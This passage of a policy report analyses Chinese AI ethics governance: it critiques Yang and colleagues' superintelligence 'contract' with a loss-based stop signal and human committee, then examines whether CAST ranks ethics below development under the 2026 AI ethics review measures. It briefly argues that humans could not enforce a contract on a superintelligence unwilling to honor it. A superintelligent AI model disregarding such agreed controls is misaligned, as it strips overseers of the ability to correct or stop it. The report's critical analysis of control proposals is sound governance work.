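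The report criticizes three common assumptions: that AI will progress smoothly from today's systems to superintelligence, that regulators can sort its risks into fixed levels, and that AI is only a tool. Yang and colleagues accept that the usual method of identifying, measuring and managing risks works for ordinary AI, but think it will fail for superintelligence, which they expect to change how people live and relate to one another. They call these changes 存在论风险, "ontological risk". The term is easy to mistranslate as "existential risk", which in English usually means human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

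Their main example is an American who, by their account, became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and died by suicide two months later, and his father then sued the company. The case supports their claim that harm can build up through a relationship rather than come from a single technical failure, but it is poor evidence about superintelligence because the chatbot was an ordinary commercial product.

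Their solution is a revisable "contract" between humans and machines. An AI system would work through each input, comparing its own prediction errors with those of a reference model. In simplified form, it would add up the differences and stop when the total passed a limit τ set by humans:

Σ (current model's loss − reference model's loss) > τ

Here "loss" measures how badly a model predicted the next piece of text or data. A second program would then look for contradictory rules. If one rule required breaking down a door to rescue somebody and another forbade damaging property, the program would label the conflict "both" to keep the contradiction from spreading through the rest of its reasoning. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public would resolve the conflict, and the system would adopt the committee's decision as a new rule.

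This is more concrete than anything in the 2026 Societies' Initiative. Yang and colleagues set targets, such as detecting at least 90 per cent of ethical conflicts, and a three-year timetable that ends with worldwide use. But these targets are not results, and the warning signal is doubtful because prediction error measures how unfamiliar something is, not how ethically wrong it is. The signal might flag a harmless text in a rare dialect and miss a common kind of fraud.

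The report is also inconsistent about how hard the problem is. A table that sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation lists value alignment (making AI act on human values) among the problems that engineers can solve and that would not cause a social crisis. If that were true of superintelligence, most of the report's proposals would be unnecessary.

Yang and colleagues are no clearer about who should have final authority. The committee is supposed to leave final decisions to humans, but a later chapter gives a superintelligence the same voting weight as a human when the parties revise the contract. They argue that an unequal contract would amount to an order, which humans would be too weak to enforce on a superintelligence. But humans would be just as unable to enforce an equal contract, so the proposal still depends on the superintelligence being willing to honor it.

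## Whether ethics is subordinate to development in CAST's AI work

A common reading of CAST's AI work is that promotion and development come first and ethics supports them. This is an interpretation, and CAST does not describe its work in these words. It is an understandable one, since none of the four services mentions ethics and much of CAST's AI work in 2026 was about getting people to use the technology. But "supports" could mean at least four things:

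- Ethics comes later in official lists.
- Officials value ethics because it is useful to development.
- Ethics receives less money and fewer staff.
- Ethics cannot stop a project.

One of these can be true without the others. For example, an unpaid ethics committee might have the power to close down a laboratory's project even if a well-funded ethics office does not.

### Order in official lists

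CAST's budget documents list ten duties taken from its charter. In CSET's *China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) 2022 Budget* (2022), a partial English translation, ethics is in the fifth duty, after academic exchange, innovation and popularization. Advice on national policy, one of the four services, comes sixth. Unless CAST values ethics above that core task, the list is not in order of importance, and its order does not support the common reading that ethics is subordinate to development.

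The rules on AI ethics review give an even stronger reason not to infer priorities from the order of a list. The government published a draft in August 2025 and the final version, the 2026 AI ethics review measures, in April 2026. CAST was among the issuing bodies both times. Article 15 lists what reviewers should examine. In the draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), human well-being shares the last of five headings with staff qualifications. In the final text it comes under the first of six, but the questions about it hardly changed. Both versions ask whether a project has scientific and social value, and whether its risks are reasonable given its benefits.

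Other lists put safety first. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* in the state-run Global Times, give the official principles for developing AI agents as safety and controllability, orderliness, innovation and application, in that order. Yet they begin their own account of AI governance with China's models, patents and chips. The order of headings can reflect emphasis, drafting habits or the drafter's interests. It would be strong evidence of priority only if the earlier item had to prevail in a conflict, and none of these lists has such a rule.

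### Ethics as a means to development

China's usual official formula is that the state should "coordinate" development and security (统筹发展和安全), which nominally favours neither. Chen and Gu apply it to AI and quote Zhu Xufeng, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, on the need to balance the two. The documents on ethics use a similar formula. The 2022 directive from the Party and the State Council, as published by Xinhua, calls for the "unity" (相统一) of promoting innovation and preventing risk, and CAST and nine other bodies repeated the phrase in Article 3 of the general ethics review measures of 2023. The development and security formula is only partly about ethics, because "security" also covers national security and political stability, so a government could give security equal weight and still neglect problems such as discrimination by algorithms.

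Other official phrases lean towards development. The 2022 directive calls science and technology ethics an important "guarantee" (保障) of the "healthy development" (健康发展) of science and technology. The best textual evidence for the common reading is the difference between the first articles of the two sets of review measures. The purposes stated in 2023 included stronger control of ethical risks and the promotion of responsible innovation. The 2026 article keeps responsible innovation and adds the healthy development of the AI industry, but no longer mentions risk control. The science ministry is listed first among the issuers in 2023 and the industry ministry in 2026, which may explain the change.

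The 2026 measures also contain a chapter on "services and promotion", which comes before the chapters on who reviews projects and how. The industry newspaper 中国电子报 (China Electronics News) says one of the chapter's aims is to reduce compliance costs for small firms. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), an English commentary with a translation, concludes that under the measures ethics is now a service companies can obtain from outside as well as a requirement they must meet.

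However, ethics may be a condition of development rather than subordinate to it. The word "healthy" limits the kind of development that officials are supposed to want, and the first requirement in the 2022 directive is "ethics first", a phrase the societies' 2026 initiative also uses. Ethics could constrain development even if it is justified as helping development, just as food inspectors can close a factory even if the government justifies inspection by pointing out that consumers buy more when they trust the food.

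Whether ethics is subordinate to development depends on which gives way when they conflict, and neither consistently takes priority under the measures. A committee must ask whether a project's risks are reasonable given its benefits, so a large enough benefit can justify a larger risk. But it must also ask whether users can control the system and intervene in its basic operation, without weighing that against the benefits.

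The changes from the draft to the final text are also inconclusive. The final version drops respect for intellectual property from the draft's list of ethical principles and adds privacy, which makes the list less friendly to business. But the draft required applicants to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse", while the final version mentions only the risks of expected applications. The developer of an AI agent could now leave criminal uses out of the assessment unless the committee asks about them.

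Officials justify ethics largely by its value to development, so the common reading is mostly right in this sense. But this does not show that ethics loses when the two conflict. A record of which projects committees refused and why would be much better evidence of what happens in those cases than any of these phrases.

### Money and staff

Searches found no breakdown of CAST's spending that separates AI ethics from popularization and support for societies. There is therefore no direct way to test whether ethics receives fewer resources, and the indirect evidence is suggestive at best.

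CSET's 2022 translation lists 16 units directly under CAST, including the national science museum, a research institute for popularization, a communication centre, a service centre for societies and another for enterprise innovation. None has ethics in its name. The 2019 list included a society for the philosophy of nature, science and technology, which was probably the unit closest to ethics. By 2022 that society was gone from the list and a publishing company had been added, though this may have been only a change in accounting. Both lists predate the joint institute at Fudan and the Ethics Society, which now do much of CAST's ethics work. Fudan hosts both organizations, so some of their costs may never appear in CAST's budget.

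The funding figures that are easy to find do little to show whether ethics is subordinate to development in CAST's AI work. According to Xinhua's *China reports rising investment in science popularization in 2024* (2026), organizations across China raised 22.22 billion yuan (about $3.19 billion) for science popularization in 2024, 3.32 per cent more than the year before. CAST accounts for only part of that national total, and there is no equivalent total for ethics to compare it with.

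Work plans list activities but don't show what CAST gives up to carry them out. In April 2026 CAST and seven other bodies, including the education and science ministries, issued *2026年全国科学道德和学风建设宣讲教育工作要点* (2026), a plan for teaching scientific morality and good academic conduct. The plan includes strengthening ethics and research integrity, and lessons on academic conduct when the university year starts in September. CAST's provincial associations lead the work locally and had to report on it by 30 November. CAST therefore has a national network for teaching researchers about conduct, which it could also use to teach them about the risks of AI. However, the plan is mainly about conduct, so not all of this work counts as AI ethics.

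CAST's plan for 2026 to 2030 might be more informative. According to Gao's report on the close of the July congress, the plan sets key indicators and measures, but searches did not turn up the plan itself. If it has a numerical target for scientific literacy but none for ethics, that would be some evidence for the common reading, because officials tend to work towards the targets their superiors judge them on.

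Even a full set of accounts would be hard to interpret. A science museum needs a building, exhibits and hundreds of staff, while an ethics guideline needs a few experts and some meetings, so CAST could spend a hundred times more on popularization and still take ethics seriously. A museum exhibit on the dangers of deepfakes would also count as popularization, although it is partly ethics work. It would be better to compare similar activities, such as the number of staff who write AI ethics guidelines and the number who organize AI promotion for companies.

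### The power to stop a project

The notice reproduced in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) lists the ten issuers of the 2026 measures, with the industry ministry first and CAST last. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) wrongly calls all ten "government departments"; CAST is a people's organization. CAST's name on the document shows that it took part in making the rules. The notice also went to local science associations, among many other bodies, to carry out.

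The measures give CAST itself no part in reviewing projects. The science ministry guides ethics supervision nationwide, and the industry ministry leads on AI. The "competent departments" that organize expert checks are departments of the State Council, to which CAST does not belong. Societies have several optional roles. The state encourages them to help write and test standards, study methods of ethics review, and educate the public, and it supports them in training specialists. Under Article 34, they may also write detailed norms and guidelines for their fields.

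For example, suppose a laboratory at a university run by a province wants to build an AI agent for intensive care. The agent would monitor patients and change their drug doses without waiting for a doctor.

Before anyone applies for review, a society could publish a guideline on medical agents or train the laboratory's staff to recognize risks. The university could ignore the guideline unless a ministry made it compulsory.

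Because the project could endanger life and health, its head has to apply to the university's ethics committee. The application covers the algorithm, the data, the testing methods, the intended users, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Article 4 of the 2023 measures, to which the new rules refer, requires such a committee only where the research touches ethically sensitive fields, although Geopolitechs describes the committees as compulsory for every institution that develops AI. Intensive care would almost certainly count as an ethically sensitive field.

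At least five committee members must attend the meeting, and they must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. For the dosing agent, they would want to know whether it still works when a sensor fails, whether a nurse can override it, and whether someone could use its logs to trace a fatal error. The university could appoint a member of a CAST society to the committee, but that person would serve as an expert, not as a representative of CAST. The committee could also invite a society's specialist as a non-voting adviser.

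The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it. If it refuses, the laboratory has three working days to appeal to the same committee.

Approval would not be enough for this agent. 中国电子报 lists three kinds of project that also need a check by outside experts:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
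- algorithms that can mobilize public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

The dosing agent clearly belongs to the last group. An equally autonomous agent that sorted library records probably would not, because autonomy alone does not trigger the check.

The university would therefore apply to the provincial authority, which would assemble a group of experts. A university directly under a central ministry would apply to the responsible State Council department instead. The experts have 30 days to judge whether the committee's opinion follows the rules and is reasonable, and the committee then makes its final decision based on their advice. Experts see only projects that a committee has already passed, so they can object to an approval but not to a refusal. A project may skip the expert check if it already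 falls under state registration or approval that includes ethics among its conditions, for example as a generative AI service.

If the agent goes ahead, the committee must normally review it again at least every six months. If the laboratory decided to use it on newborn babies, the risks would change so much that the project would probably need a new review and expert check. The committee can suspend or end the project at any stage if necessary. If the laboratory breaks the rules, the authorities can investigate and punish it under the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress.

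The laboratory never needs CAST's permission. Article 11 comes closest to giving CAST such power, because it lets provincial authorities and competent departments set up ethics "service centres" at suitable organizations. A centre can review, and refuse, projects from institutions that lack an adequate committee. The article does not prevent an authority from choosing a CAST society or a local science association as the host, whose staff could then, under government supervision, stop a project. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot of ethics review and services in provinces that have national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Its results should show which organizations receive this role.

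On paper, then, an ethics committee in China can stop an AI project, but CAST cannot. But the committee belongs to the university that stands to benefit from the grant and the publication, although the university is obliged to protect the committee's independence. Ethics is also defined more broadly than many readers would expect. In its introduction to the draft, CSET explains that reviewers must confirm that a technology does not threaten human life or the "Communist Party-led social order". A committee could therefore stop a harmless project for political reasons, which would tell us little about how well the system protects patients.

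CAST's lack of a veto is weak evidence about its priorities, because a federation of learned societies would normally lack regulatory power even if it cared only about ethics. The measures also give CAST no power to make the university build the dosing agent or to let a hospital use it, so its lack of power limits promotion as well. The choices CAST does control are more revealing, and Article 34 gives its societies an obvious one. If a medical society published a guideline for dosing agents with a safety test that some of them would fail, the university's committee would have a clear reason to refuse the ones that failed.
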